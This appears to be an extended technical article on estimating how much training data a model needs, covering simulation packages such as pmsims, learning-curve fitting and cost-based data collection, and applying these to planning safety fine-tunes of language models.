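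The base model also affects how often a safety-tuned model fails. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training, twice each with different seeds. They measured how often the 150 trained models failed to refuse harmful requests that used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the examples in later training for 19%. For a developer who has already chosen a base model, only the last of these sources remains, plus variation from the choice of safety examples, which the study held fixed.

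### How pmsims finds a sample size

Simulation can show directly how often a sample of a given size succeeds. Shamsutdinova and colleagues built *pmsims*, a free R package that does this in four steps.

1. **Describe the study.** The user supplies a program that generates artificial patients, the type of model to fit and a performance metric. The user also states the performance $M^{\text{ideal}}$ that the model would reach with a very large sample and the loss $d$ that is acceptable, which sets the target at $M^* = M^{\text{ideal}} - d$.
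2. **Tune the generator.** The package adjusts the artificial data until they have the right prevalence and a model fitted to a very large sample reaches $M^{\text{ideal}}$.
3. **Estimate the learning curve.** At each candidate size, the package generates many training sets, fits a model to each, tests every model on a large independent test set and takes the 20th percentile of the results.
4. **Read off the answer.** The required sample size is the smallest $n$ at which the 20th percentile reaches $M^*$.

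For a yes/no outcome, the standard generator draws independent predictors from bell curves and gives every useful predictor the same weight,

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{p_{\text{signal}}}},$$

where $p_{\text{signal}}$ is the number of useful predictors and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log-odds across patients. A larger $\sigma$ spreads the risks further apart and so raises the AUC. The package searches for the $\sigma$ and the average log-odds that together produce the AUC and prevalence the user has specified.

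Trying every sample size would take too long, so *pmsims* uses a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an estimate of its uncertainty. After each round of simulations, the package updates the curve and uses it to choose the next size to try. Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation*, recommend at least 20 fitted models per size and about 1,000 in total, enough for roughly 50 sizes. With 20 models, the 20th percentile depends mostly on the fourth- or fifth-worst one, so it is noisy. The curve reduces the noise by combining results from neighbouring sizes.

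Olaniran and colleagues then checked the package's recommendations under the mean criterion. Models built with the recommended sample sizes came within 1% of the performance target, whereas those built with the closed-form formula's sample size missed it by up to 9.84% when the predictors separated patients well. Liang and colleagues found a similar shortfall at high AUCs. But the simulated patients came from the same kind of simple generator that the package assumes, so the result supports the search method but is little evidence about whether the generator resembles real patients.

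Shamsutdinova and colleagues applied many planning methods to three clinical cases. The two middle columns below use the same criterion, an 80% chance of a calibration slope of at least 0.90. *samplesizedev* is another simulation package.

| Case | *pmsims* | *samplesizedev* | Range across methods, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 predictors, prevalence 6.3%, AUC 0.82 | 3,510 | 940 | 200–6,000 |
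| 44 predictors, prevalence 11%, AUC 0.86 | 4,198 | 5,047 | 1,000–15,000 |
| 17 predictors, prevalence 25%, AUC 0.80 | 1,439 | 1,857 | 1,000–15,000 |

Much of the range comes from methods with different targets rather than from error. Shamsutdinova and colleagues call the two packages' estimates comparable, but in the first case they differ almost fourfold for the same criterion. When the fitted model had the wrong form for the simulated data, the requirement for logistic regression rose above 20,000. Machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as much data as logistic regression on average. A required sample size therefore means little unless the planner also states the target, the data generator and the type of model.

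### The same sample size gives different models different chances

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, extend simulation to any training method and any metric. The user specifies a reference model, an equation that stands in for the truth, and simulates a population of at least 100,000 people from it. For a given sample size, the user draws a training set, builds a model exactly as planned, including any tuning, and compares its performance with the reference model's on the whole population. The difference is the model's degradation. Riley and colleagues recommend repeating this at least 1,000 times per sample size to estimate the average degradation, its spread and the probability of meeting any target.

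The example is a model that predicts complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. The model has 10 predictor weights, and the closed-form formula gives a minimum sample size of 456 women. The results below are for that sample size.

| Method | Average slope (95% range) | Chance of slope 0.90–1.10 | Chance of slope 0.85–1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.89 (0.69–1.14) | 0.36 | 0.57 |
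| Ridge penalty, Bayesian | 1.00 (0.74–1.35) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ridge penalty, cross-validated | 1.10 (0.82–1.50) | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 1.63 (1.26–2.09) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.22 (0.19–0.25) | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian ridge model sets the strength of its penalty starting from a prior distribution, while the cross-validated ridge model tests several strengths on held-out parts of the data. Random forests and gradient boosting are both tree ensembles. The article's text gives the Bayesian model a 0.70 chance of a slope between 0.90 and 1.10, but in its results table 0.70 is the chance for the wider range.

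The Bayesian model needs about 1,000 women, more than twice the formula's minimum, to raise its chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 from 0.70 to 0.90. The tree-based models have a different problem, because their slopes vary around the wrong value. With 75 women, the shallow random forest had an average slope of 0.97 and a 0.40 chance of a slope between 0.90 and 1.10. That chance fell to zero with 456 women, although the forest ranked patients better. More data lowered the probability of success on this metric, at least with the forest's settings held fixed. A sample size search that relies on steady improvement could miss such a reversal.

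The choice of metric can also make a tiny sample look sufficient. Riley and colleagues measured net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly. At 75 women, the Bayesian ridge model kept about 92% of the reference model's net benefit on average. But treating everyone without a model would keep 88%, because 68% of the women had complications and the threshold for treatment was a risk of 50%. Similarly, a model that refuses every prompt can meet a target for the unsafe rate.

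### Why individuals and subgroups need the most data

A model can be well calibrated overall and still give unreliable predictions for particular people. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, calculate this for logistic regression. For a person with predictor values $x$ and estimated risk $\hat{p}$,

$$\operatorname{var}\left(\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}\right) = \frac{1}{n}\, x\, I^{-1} x^{\top},$$

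where $I$ is the average information that one patient contributes about the weights. The uncertainty is larger for people with unusual combinations of predictors, because few patients in the data resemble them. It shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

In one example, Riley and colleagues predict foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes/no risk factors. The closed-form formula requires 453 participants. Someone with all three risk factors has a true risk of 49%, but at that sample size the 95% interval runs from 28% to 70%. Only about 2% of people are in this group, so the data would contain about 10 of them. Narrowing the interval to at most 10 percentage points for everyone would require 9,126 participants. Whether that many are needed depends on how doctors will use the predictions. If doctors start preventive treatment at a risk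 of 6%, the whole interval is above the threshold, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 participants sufficient. For a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224.

An average interval width can hide much wider intervals for some patients. A second example was a model of kidney injury that used ethnicity as a predictor. With a sample of 795 patients, its intervals averaged 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. The overall average was 17 because 72% of the patients were White.

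For a safety fine-tune, the natural subgroups are types of harm, languages and styles of attack. If 2% of 5,000 safety examples concern one type of harm, the model learns about it from 100 examples, and the overall unsafe rate could be acceptable even if the rate for that type is high. Annotators can write more examples of the rare type, an option clinical researchers often lack, so a developer need not enlarge the whole data set twentyfold to strengthen one part of it.

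### Repeated fine-tunes in place of simulated patients

Both groups demonstrated their methods on clinical prediction models, so applying this approach to a safety fine-tune is an inference. The planner would use random subsets of a labelled pilot pool in place of simulated patients. They would fix the base model, training settings, test prompts and ceilings, then choose several training sizes. At each size, they would draw many subsets, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each with a new seed, and calculate the share of runs that stay within every ceiling. The required size is the smallest at which that share reaches the chosen assurance.

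The subsets should be small compared with the pool. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the pool share about 80% of their examples, so the models trained on them will be too similar. For a simple average, subsets of that size show only about 45% of the standard deviation that independent samples would show. Resampling also cannot produce more distinct examples than the pool contains, so planning for a larger data set requires fitting a curve and extending it beyond the pool's size. A *pmsims* user states the performance expected from a very large sample, but nobody knows this figure for a new safety fine-tune. If the unsafe rate levels off above the ceiling, no amount of the same data will be enough.

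A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the probability of passing. If 8 out of 10 runs pass, the 95% interval for the true probability extends from 44% to 97%. It takes 14 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 80%. Safety researchers usually do far fewer runs. *DACE* (2026), a study of adversarial safety training, used three seeds for one of its three models and a single run for each of the others. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used three seeds for most model sizes but initially only one for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. Three seeds can be enough to establish a large difference between two methods, but three passes out of three are compatible with a true probability of passing as low as 37%.

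Small fine-tunes take little computing time, so a team can repeat them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the computing time for three safety data sets on the same base model. The last two columns below multiply the paper's figures by the number of runs.

| Safety data set | One run (GPU-hours) | 14 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
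| Less is Safer, 2,400 examples | 0.99 | 14 | 990 |
| TRIDENT, 19,000–26,000 examples | 11.5 | 161 | 11,500 |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples | 289.2 | 4,049 | 289,200 |

Riley and colleagues fitted 1,000 penalised regressions in R in about 10 minutes on a laptop. A thousand fine-tunes on WildJailbreak would take a single GPU 33 years, not counting the time to test each model. A planner could manage 14 runs at a few small sizes, but probably not a full search at large ones.

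This approach has no credible way to generate future harmful prompts, even with unlimited computing. Resampling a pilot treats next year's prompts as more draws from the same pool, but attackers deliberately look for prompts that the training did not cover. An assurance of 80% therefore holds only for prompts like those in the pilot.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the source of the training data had a far larger effect than an eightfold increase in its amount. A Llama model fine-tuned on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, one of TRIDENT's two parts, had an unsafe rate of 8.1% on a set of jailbreak prompts and an over-refusal rate of 56.4% on XSTest. Using all 19,000 TRIDENT-Edge examples changed these rates only to 7.3% and 59.2%. With 2,400 random examples from WildJailbreak instead, they were 32.1% and 12.4%. A planner who resampled only one source would miss the effect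 of changing the source.

Red-team data may also become outdated quickly when the base model changes. Chang and colleagues tested 91 attack templates, which are standard wordings that can wrap any harmful request. The best template against one model was also the best against another in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of post-training examples, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. However, the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. An old collection of attacks can therefore give a rough estimate of the average success rate on a new model, but it doesn't reliably show which attacks will be the most dangerous.

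One partial remedy is to plan for several scenarios. Riley and colleagues' framework can pick a reference model at random from a weighted list before each simulated study, so that the results reflect uncertainty about which model is correct. A safety planner could similarly leave one style of attack at a time out of the training pool and test on it. If the share of successful runs drops sharply whenever a style is missing, the developer should probably spend the budget on new kinds of attack rather than more examples of existing ones.

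## Fitting a learning curve to a pilot and collecting data in rounds

To forecast beyond the size of the pilot pool, a planner has to choose a formula for the learning curve. The usual choice is a power law with a floor:

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c,$$

where

- $n$ is the number of training examples;
- $c$ is the floor;
- $a$ sets the size of the removable error, $a\,n^{-b}$, which would equal $a$ at a single example if the formula held that far down;
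- $b$ sets how fast the removable error shrinks, since $k$ times as much data multiplies it by $k^{-b}$.

Solving for $n$ gives the data needed to reach a target error $e^*$:

$$n = \left(\frac{a}{e^*-c}\right)^{1/b}, \qquad e^* > c.$$

If the target is at or below the floor, no amount of data is enough.

Halving the removable error takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data, which is 4 times at $b$ = 0.5, about 7 times at 0.35 and about 20,000 times at 0.07. According to Viering and Loog, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* found values of $b$ from 0.07 to 0.35 across image, speech and language tasks.

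### Two floors that fit the same pilot

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on safety datasets of five different sizes, measures the unsafe rate each time, and fits two curves to the results, $190\,n^{-0.5} + 1$ and $240\,n^{-0.565} + 2.2$, where $n$ is the dataset size and both curves give the unsafe rate in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Safety examples | Measured unsafe rate | Curve with a 1% floor | Curve with a 2.2% floor |
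|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 200 | 14.3% | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| 400 | 10.4% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 800 | 7.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1,600 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

Both curves typically differ from the measurements by about 0.1 points. They give similar data requirements for a target of 5%, about 2,300 and 2,600 examples, but for 3% they give about 9,000 and 24,200. For 2%, the curve with the 1% floor gives 36,100 examples, while the other curve never reaches the target.

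The pilot data cannot show which curve is right. With 500 test prompts, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.3 points, much larger than the gap between the curves. Even at 6,400 examples, four times the largest pilot size, the curves predict rates only 0.5 points apart, 3.4% and 3.9%.

The same problem occurs with real data. *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2023) fitted this formula to models that predict whether breast cancer patients die within five years. With 150 patients, weighted nonlinear least squares estimated the floor as 0.00 with a standard error of about 850,000, although the floor must lie between 0 and 1. With all 1,978 patients, the estimate was 0.24 with a standard error of 0.003.

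In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 21 chest X-ray findings on top of four pretrained image models. They fitted learning curves to results from training sets with up to about 50 positive cases, then used the curves to estimate how many cases they would need to reach an AUC of 0.90. For fluid in the lung fissures, the estimates were 45 cases with one pretrained model, 246,000 with another and infinitely many with a third. The AUCs measured on all the available data were 0.95, 0.75 and 0.64 respectively, so the fits at least ranked the three models correctly.

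Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases are often enough to predict performance. Their results support using a small pilot to reject an unsuitable base model, but give weaker support for forecasting exact data requirements. One forecast for partly collapsed lungs was 67 cases, but the measured AUC on all the data was only 0.81. If the full dataset had more than 67 such cases, which seems likely for a common finding, the forecast was too low.

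### Curve families

The power law is one of several formulas in use.

| Family | Formula for the error | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | $a\,n^{-b} + c$ | Each doubling removes the same share of the removable error |
| Exponential with a floor | $a\,e^{-bn} + c$ | Each extra batch of a fixed size removes the same share |
| Logarithmic | $c - a\ln n$ | Each doubling removes the same number of points, without a floor |

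Suppose the removable error is 4 points at 1,000 examples and 2 points at 2,000. An exponential curve through those points reaches 0.1 points at about 6,300 examples, whereas a power law reaches it at 40,000. The logarithmic curve reaches zero at 4,000 examples and then goes negative, so it can only be right over a limited range.

Researchers still disagree about which type of curve to use. *SpiderNets* (2025), which models how much fear a picture causes, uses exponential curves for data sets of 50 to 313 images. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) uses logarithmic curves for classifiers of motion-sensor data. The choice of curve can determine the estimate regardless of the data. For example, *SpiderNets* reports how many images give 50% and 95% of the total improvement. On an exponential curve that starts from zero images, the second number is always 4.3 times the first. On a power law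 with $b$ = 0.5, the same improvement, from half of the removable error to a twentieth, takes 100 times as much data.

Viering and Loog found that the power law with a floor often extrapolates well, but they also describe a study of 121 data sets in which the exponential had the lowest error 64 times and the power law 13 times. That study judged each curve only on the points used to fit it, which is a weak test of a forecast because nearly any sensible curve fits those points well. John, Kors and colleagues (2020), in *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?*, fitted power laws to 227 clinical learning curves. At 1,000 patients with the outcome, the middle half of the errors lay between −0.0014 and 0.0019 in AUC. These were interpolation errors, so they don't show how well the curves predict beyond the data.

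Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*. They trained a small language model to classify film reviews (two data sets), news articles and encyclopedia entries. For each task, they fitted curves to the model's accuracy after training on 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of the data, then checked the curves' predictions for 55% to 100%. The pilots therefore had at most about 1,750 examples for the smallest data set and 39,200 for the largest. An ensemble of three formulas predicted accuracy to within about 0.9 points on average and was the best option on three of the four tasks.

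This study also compared formulas in a separate fit to one set of film reviews. A power law without a floor missed by 4.2 points on average, while one with a floor missed by 0.8. Giving the larger training sets more weight cut the error with a floor to 0.4, presumably because small random samples produce noisier models.

An error of 0.9 points is small for a tenfold extrapolation, but Chang and colleagues did not test how well the curve predicts the number of examples needed to reach a target. On the invented curve with the 1% floor, a 3% unsafe rate takes about 9,000 examples. If the predicted rate were off by up to 0.9 points in either direction, the planner would order anywhere from 4,300 to 29,800. Chang and colleagues also tried a shortcut. They found the size where the fitted curve had almost stopped improving and treated the accuracy there as final, but this missed the accuracy on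 the full data by 2.4 to 5.6 points.

### Uncertainty bands and borrowed curves

A single fitted curve gives no sign of how wrong it may be. Dayimu and colleagues therefore also used a Gaussian process, which treats the learning curve as a random function centred on a power law. The covariance between the deviations from the power law at two sizes $n_i$ and $n_j$ is

$$\phi^2 \exp\left(-\rho\,|n_i-n_j|^2\right),$$

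where $\phi$ sets how far the curve may stray and $\rho$ how quickly the similarity between sizes fades. Measurements therefore constrain the curve tightly at nearby sizes and less tightly at distant ones, which produces an uncertainty band.

They tested this on a second set of 1,640 breast cancer patients by pretending that only 50 had joined the study so far. From those 50, they forecast the C-statistic for all 1,640. The C-statistic is a ranking measure that equals the AUC when the outcome is yes/no. They then repeated the forecast, also using the first data set. In the least-squares version, the falling part of the curve came from the larger study and only the floor came from the 50 patients. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

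| Method | Death within five years | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 (0.56–1.23) | 0.83 (0.49–1.16) |
| Gaussian process | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) |
| Least squares with borrowed curve | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process with borrowed curve | 0.73 (0.72–0.73) | 0.70 (0.69–0.70) |
| Measured with all patients | 0.76 (0.70–0.81) | 0.69 (0.64–0.73) |

The Gaussian process did much better than least squares, whose intervals include impossible values above 1. But only about five of 50 patients would have died within five years, so much of its accuracy probably came from its prior assumptions about plausible curves. Shamsutdinova and colleagues cite this work as showing that similar outside data improve extrapolation. In this example, borrowing improved only one of four forecasts, the Gaussian process forecast of survival time. For five-year deaths, it narrowed the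 band so much that the measured value fell outside. A curve from a related study can reduce apparent uncertainty without making the forecast more accurate.

Borrowing may work better when the curves come from closely related models. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) had complete curves of translation quality against data size for models with 175 and 615 million parameters. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, they kept only the beginning of each curve and predicted the last nine points. Their Gaussian process fits one shared curve, lets each model and language pair deviate from it, and learns which deviations tend to occur together. Its average predictions were more accurate than those of the alternatives, including standard formulas fitted to the same data, but they were also more uncertain.

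Schram and colleagues also used the bands to decide what to measure next. In a separate experiment on how loss changes with computing power, they repeatedly trained the model whose predicted curve was most uncertain. This gave more consistent forecasts than choosing models at random and used less computing power than starting with the largest. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) likewise reports that bands built from past curves were more accurate and better calibrated than power-law fits, but its curves tracked performance over repeated passes through a fixed data set, not performance as the data set grew.

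A developer who has safety-tuned several earlier models could reuse the steepness of their learning curves in the same way, though this is an inference from translation and medicine. The developer would still need to measure the floor again, because a new base model or a new style of attack could change it.

### Peaks, dips and sudden drops

All these formulas assume that error falls smoothly as data are added. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which it does not, even when error is averaged over many random training sets. The table adds the sudden drops that Yan and colleagues observed, and the last column gives their counts for 72 carefully selected data sets.

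| Shape | What happens to the error | One mechanism | Share of curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Falls, rises, then falls again | When there are about as many examples as inputs, small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the weights | 4.4% |
| Dip | Falls, then rises and does not recover | The model cannot represent the true pattern, and training optimises something other than the measured error | 7.1% |
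| Steady worsening | Rises with more data | A decision tree chooses one input at a time when only the combination matters | Not counted separately |
| Sudden drop | Stays flat, then falls abruptly | The parts of a small neural network all do the same job until there are enough data for them to specialise | Not counted separately |

At some point, 11.1% of the curves got worse by a statistically significant amount. The 4.4% for peaks is less certain, because the tests could produce up to 5% false positives in the worst case. Yan and colleagues found irregular shapes in 1.5% of curves for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for small neural networks. Standardizing the inputs removed most of the neural networks' irregularities, and some of the networks' peaks were a side effect of how batch size interacted with training set size.

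These shapes make curve fitting much less reliable. The typical squared error of a power-law fit was more than ten times as large for curves that rose somewhere as for curves that never rose. A sudden drop is worse for a planner, because the improvement can't be predicted from a pilot that ends on the flat stretch before it.

Nobody has counted how often these shapes occur in safety fine-tunes, but supervised fine-tuning always meets one of the two conditions for a dip, because training makes the desired responses more probable while the planner measures unsafe answers and over-refusals. A planner should therefore look at the plotted points before trusting a fit, and repeat the run at any dataset size where the error goes up.

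### Collecting part of the data, then refitting

Because forecasts from small pilots are so uncertain, a developer can buy some of the data, measure again and update the forecast. Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, set this out as a loop:

1. Train the model on up to ten nested subsets of the data in hand and record the scores.
2. Fit a curve and solve it for the size that reaches the target.
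3. Collect that much data, retrain and measure.
4. If the score is still too low, add the new point, refit and repeat until the rounds run out.

They simulated the loop on image classification, object detection and image segmentation. Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, takes about 900,000 images. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 with errors of 1 to 6 percentage points, but those errors made the estimates of how many images were needed wrong by 120,000 to 310,000.

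A curve's accuracy at predicting scores was also a poor guide to how well it estimated the amount of data needed. With only 10% of ImageNet, an arctangent curve had an average prediction error of 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. Yet for the 67% target, using the arctangent curve would have meant collecting about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times too many. It generally overestimated the data needed, while the power law and the other two formulas usually underestimated it.

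Mahmood and colleagues proposed a correction factor $\tau$ for the formulas that underestimate how much data is needed. The planner aims for $V^* + \tau$ instead of the target score $V^*$. They chose $\tau$ on the image data set CIFAR-10, as the smallest value that would have met every target there, and then applied it to other tasks. The table shows the results for the power law on five of those tasks. Each number is the lowest ratio of data collected to data needed across the targets, so a number below 1 means the loop missed at least one target.

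| Task | One round | One round with $\tau$ | Five rounds | Five rounds with $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, classification | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet, classification | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| VOC, object detection | 1.08 | 6.42 | 1.10 | 2.03 |
| BDD100K, segmentation | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes, segmentation | 0.58 | 24.58 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

With a single round, using the uncorrected power law led to collecting as little as 43% to 58% of the data needed on four of the five tasks. Adding the correction led to collecting far too much on some of those tasks, in one case by a factor of almost 25. Extra rounds without a correction brought the total close to the amount needed, but it still fell short. Using both extra rounds and a correction worked best, and Mahmood and colleagues recommend planning for up to five rounds with a correction.

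If there is time for only one round, they suggest fitting several formulas and using the smallest and largest estimates as bounds. For image classification, these bounds contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. But the bounds can be very wide. For 3D object detection with 10% of the data, they ranged on average from 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement.

The simulations read each new score off a smooth curve instead of retraining the model, so they left out most of the noise a real developer would face. That noise matters when collection stops as soon as the model passes. A model with a true unsafe rate of 2.5%, tested on 500 prompts against a 2% ceiling, has about a 29% chance of passing by luck. If the true rate did not improve over five rounds, each with fresh test prompts, the chance of at least one lucky pass would be about 82%.

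The correction is also harder to apply near a floor. On the invented curve with the 1% floor, aiming for 1.5% instead of 2% raises the requirement from 36,100 examples to 144,400. A sensible first round would be much smaller and would mainly serve to find where the curve flattens.

### When the next label costs more than it saves

A correction factor ignores prices. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, included them by giving each label a cost $w$ and failure a penalty $P$. Let $n_0$ be the number of examples in hand and $F(q)$ the probability that $q$ examples are enough. With one round left, the planner chooses $q$ to minimise

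$$w\,(q-n_0) + P\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr).$$

At the best size, $w = P\,F'(q)$, which means the last label costs as much as it saves by making failure less likely. Each label after that costs more than it saves.

To estimate $F$, they resample the pilot's learning-curve points many times, fit a curve to each resample and record the dataset size at which the curve reaches the target. In an invented example, a developer has 2,000 safety examples, pays $5 for each new one and would lose $200,000 by missing the target.

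| Total examples | Share of fitted curves that meet the target | Cost of this step | Expected saving from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | – | – |
| 5,000 | 35% | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | 60% | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 20,000 | 75% | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 40,000 | 80% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Among these sizes, the developer should stop at 10,000 and accept a 40% risk of failure. If missing the target would cost $1 million, the best size is 20,000. Some of the remaining 20% of curves may have a floor above the target, in which case no budget would remove the risk. Mahmood and colleagues assume that a finite amount of data is always enough to reach the target, so a safety planner would have to count those curves separately.

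In simulations, the method failed far less often than ordering the amount of data given by a single power-law fit. On ImageNet, the failure rate was 37% instead of 99% with one round, and 2% instead of 56% with five. The penalties were as large as the cost of 1 million to 100 million labels, which encouraged cautious ordering. In one driving task with a single round, the successful runs cost about three times the minimum on average.

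Ordering two kinds of data at different prices was harder. In one test with a single round, the method still failed 40% of the time, and its successful runs cost an average of about 43 times the minimum, even after Mahmood and colleagues removed the most extreme cases. With five rounds, the failure rate fell to 24% and the average cost of successful runs to about six times the minimum. A safety fine-tune needs harmful, borderline and red-team examples, so deciding how much of each to order is at least as hard.

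Another cost rule needs no target. Viering and Loog describe work by Last that puts a price on each label and on each error. If $K$ is what it would cost for the model to fail on every harmful prompt it will ever receive, the total cost is $wn + K(a\,n^{-b}+c)$, which is lowest at

$$n = \left(\frac{K\,a\,b}{w}\right)^{1/(1+b)}.$$

The floor $c$ drops out because more data cannot change it. For $K$ = $1 million and labels at $5, the two invented curves from the start give about 3,300 and 3,000 examples, although they gave completely different answers for the 2% target. The pilot determines the curve's slope near the measured sizes much more precisely than the level where it flattens out.

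$K$ is hard to choose. A developer may be able to price a mistaken refusal, but a price for an answer that helps someone cause serious harm would be little more than a guess. The rule also stops at an unsafe rate of about 4% to 5% in this example, which the developer may find unacceptable regardless of cost. The rule is better suited to deciding whether to improve a model that already meets its target. In John and colleagues' clinical curves, giving up 0.02 of AUC would have saved a median of 78.5% of the data, and giving up 0.001 would have saved 9.5%.

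## Predicting a task's data needs from 32 labelled examples

Fitting a learning curve requires labelling a pilot data set and fine-tuning the model several times. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) forecast the curve from 32 labelled examples, without fine-tuning the model on the new task. They calculate how each example would change the model's weights. If most of these changes are similar, the model should learn the task quickly.

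### Thirty tasks with very different needs

Je and Raffel first measured how widely data needs vary across tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, using training sets of 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples. Most tasks involve answering multiple-choice questions or classifying text, such as spotting drug side effects in medical reports or sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories. The number of examples needed ranged from a few dozen to thousands.

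The model's accuracy before fine-tuning, called zero-shot accuracy, is a poor guide to how much data a task needs. The model started at 25% accuracy on one logic puzzle and 20% on another. It reached perfect accuracy on the first with at most 800 examples, but the second was among the slowest tasks to learn.

To compare tasks, Je and Raffel rescale both axes of the learning curve to run from 0 to 1:

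$$x = \frac{\log n}{\log 5000}, \qquad y = \frac{\text{acc}(n)-\text{acc}(0)}{\text{acc}_{\max}-\text{acc}(0)}.$$

Here $\text{acc}(n)$ is the accuracy after training on $n$ examples, and $\text{acc}(0)$ is the zero-shot accuracy. The ceiling, $\text{acc}_{\max}$, is human-level accuracy or the best accuracy the fine-tuned model reached, whichever is higher. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 50 to 100 examples is as wide as the step from 2,500 to 5,000.

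The area under this rescaled curve, $A$, is near 1 if a few examples bring most of the improvement and near 0 if most of it comes only after many examples. (It is unrelated to a classifier's AUC.) Across the 30 tasks, $A$ ranged from 0.165 to 0.770, and its rank correlation with zero-shot accuracy was only −0.31.

### From gradients to a data requirement

For a new task, the method has six steps.

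1. **Find hard examples.** Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and keep the 10% with the lowest confidence, which is the average probability the model assigns to the tokens of its own answer.
2. **Label 32 of them**, chosen at random.
3. **Calculate a gradient for each.** The gradient describes how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on that example. To save memory, Je and Raffel use only the weights of a rank-64 low-rank adapter.
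4. **Compare the gradients.** The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The 32 examples form 496 pairs, and the median similarity across these pairs is the score $s$.
5. **Convert the score into an area** with a straight line fitted to tasks whose curves are already known. For this Llama model, the line is $A = 0.310 + 0.545\,s$.
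6. **Draw the curve** $y = x^p$ with $p = (1-A)/A$. The area under $x^p$ from 0 to 1 is $1/(p+1)$, so this choice of $p$ makes the area exactly $A$.

Agreeing gradients should mean fast learning because a training step on one example then also helps with the others. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of two examples, a small step of size $\eta$ on example $i$ changes the loss on example $j$ by about

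$$-\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j.$$

When the gradients point the same way, the loss on $j$ falls too. When they are unrelated, the model has to learn each example separately. When they conflict, learning one example partly undoes the other. Je and Raffel took the idea from research on training one model for several tasks at once, and leave a fuller theory to later work.

Suppose the score is 0.35. Then $A$ is 0.50 and $p$ is 1, so the rescaled curve is a straight line. Reaching 80% of the possible improvement requires $x$ = 0.8, which is $5000^{0.8}$, or about 910 examples. For any target $y$, the formula is

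$$n = 5000^{\,y^{A/(1-A)}}.$$

The table shows how the requirement changes if the predicted area is off by 0.086 in either direction, which was the method's average error.

| Area $A$ | 50% of the improvement | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.414 | 185 | 1,440 | 3,690 |
| 0.500 | 71 | 910 | 3,270 |
| 0.586 | 24 | 500 | 2,750 |

At the 95% target, the area makes much less difference, because every curve has to reach the ceiling at exactly 5,000 examples. The logic puzzle has the highest measured area, 0.770, which still gives a requirement of about 1,300 examples, although the model solved the puzzle perfectly with at most 800.

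### How accurate the forecasts were

Je and Raffel predicted each task's area from its gradient score, using a line fitted to the other 29 tasks. The score had a rank correlation of 0.675 with the measured areas, and the predicted areas were off by 0.086 on average. Guessing the average area of the other 29 tasks gives an error of about 0.128, calculated from their published areas, so using the gradient score reduces the error by about a third. Their own baseline makes an assumption few planners would make, that nothing improves before 5,000 examples, and has an error of 0.391.

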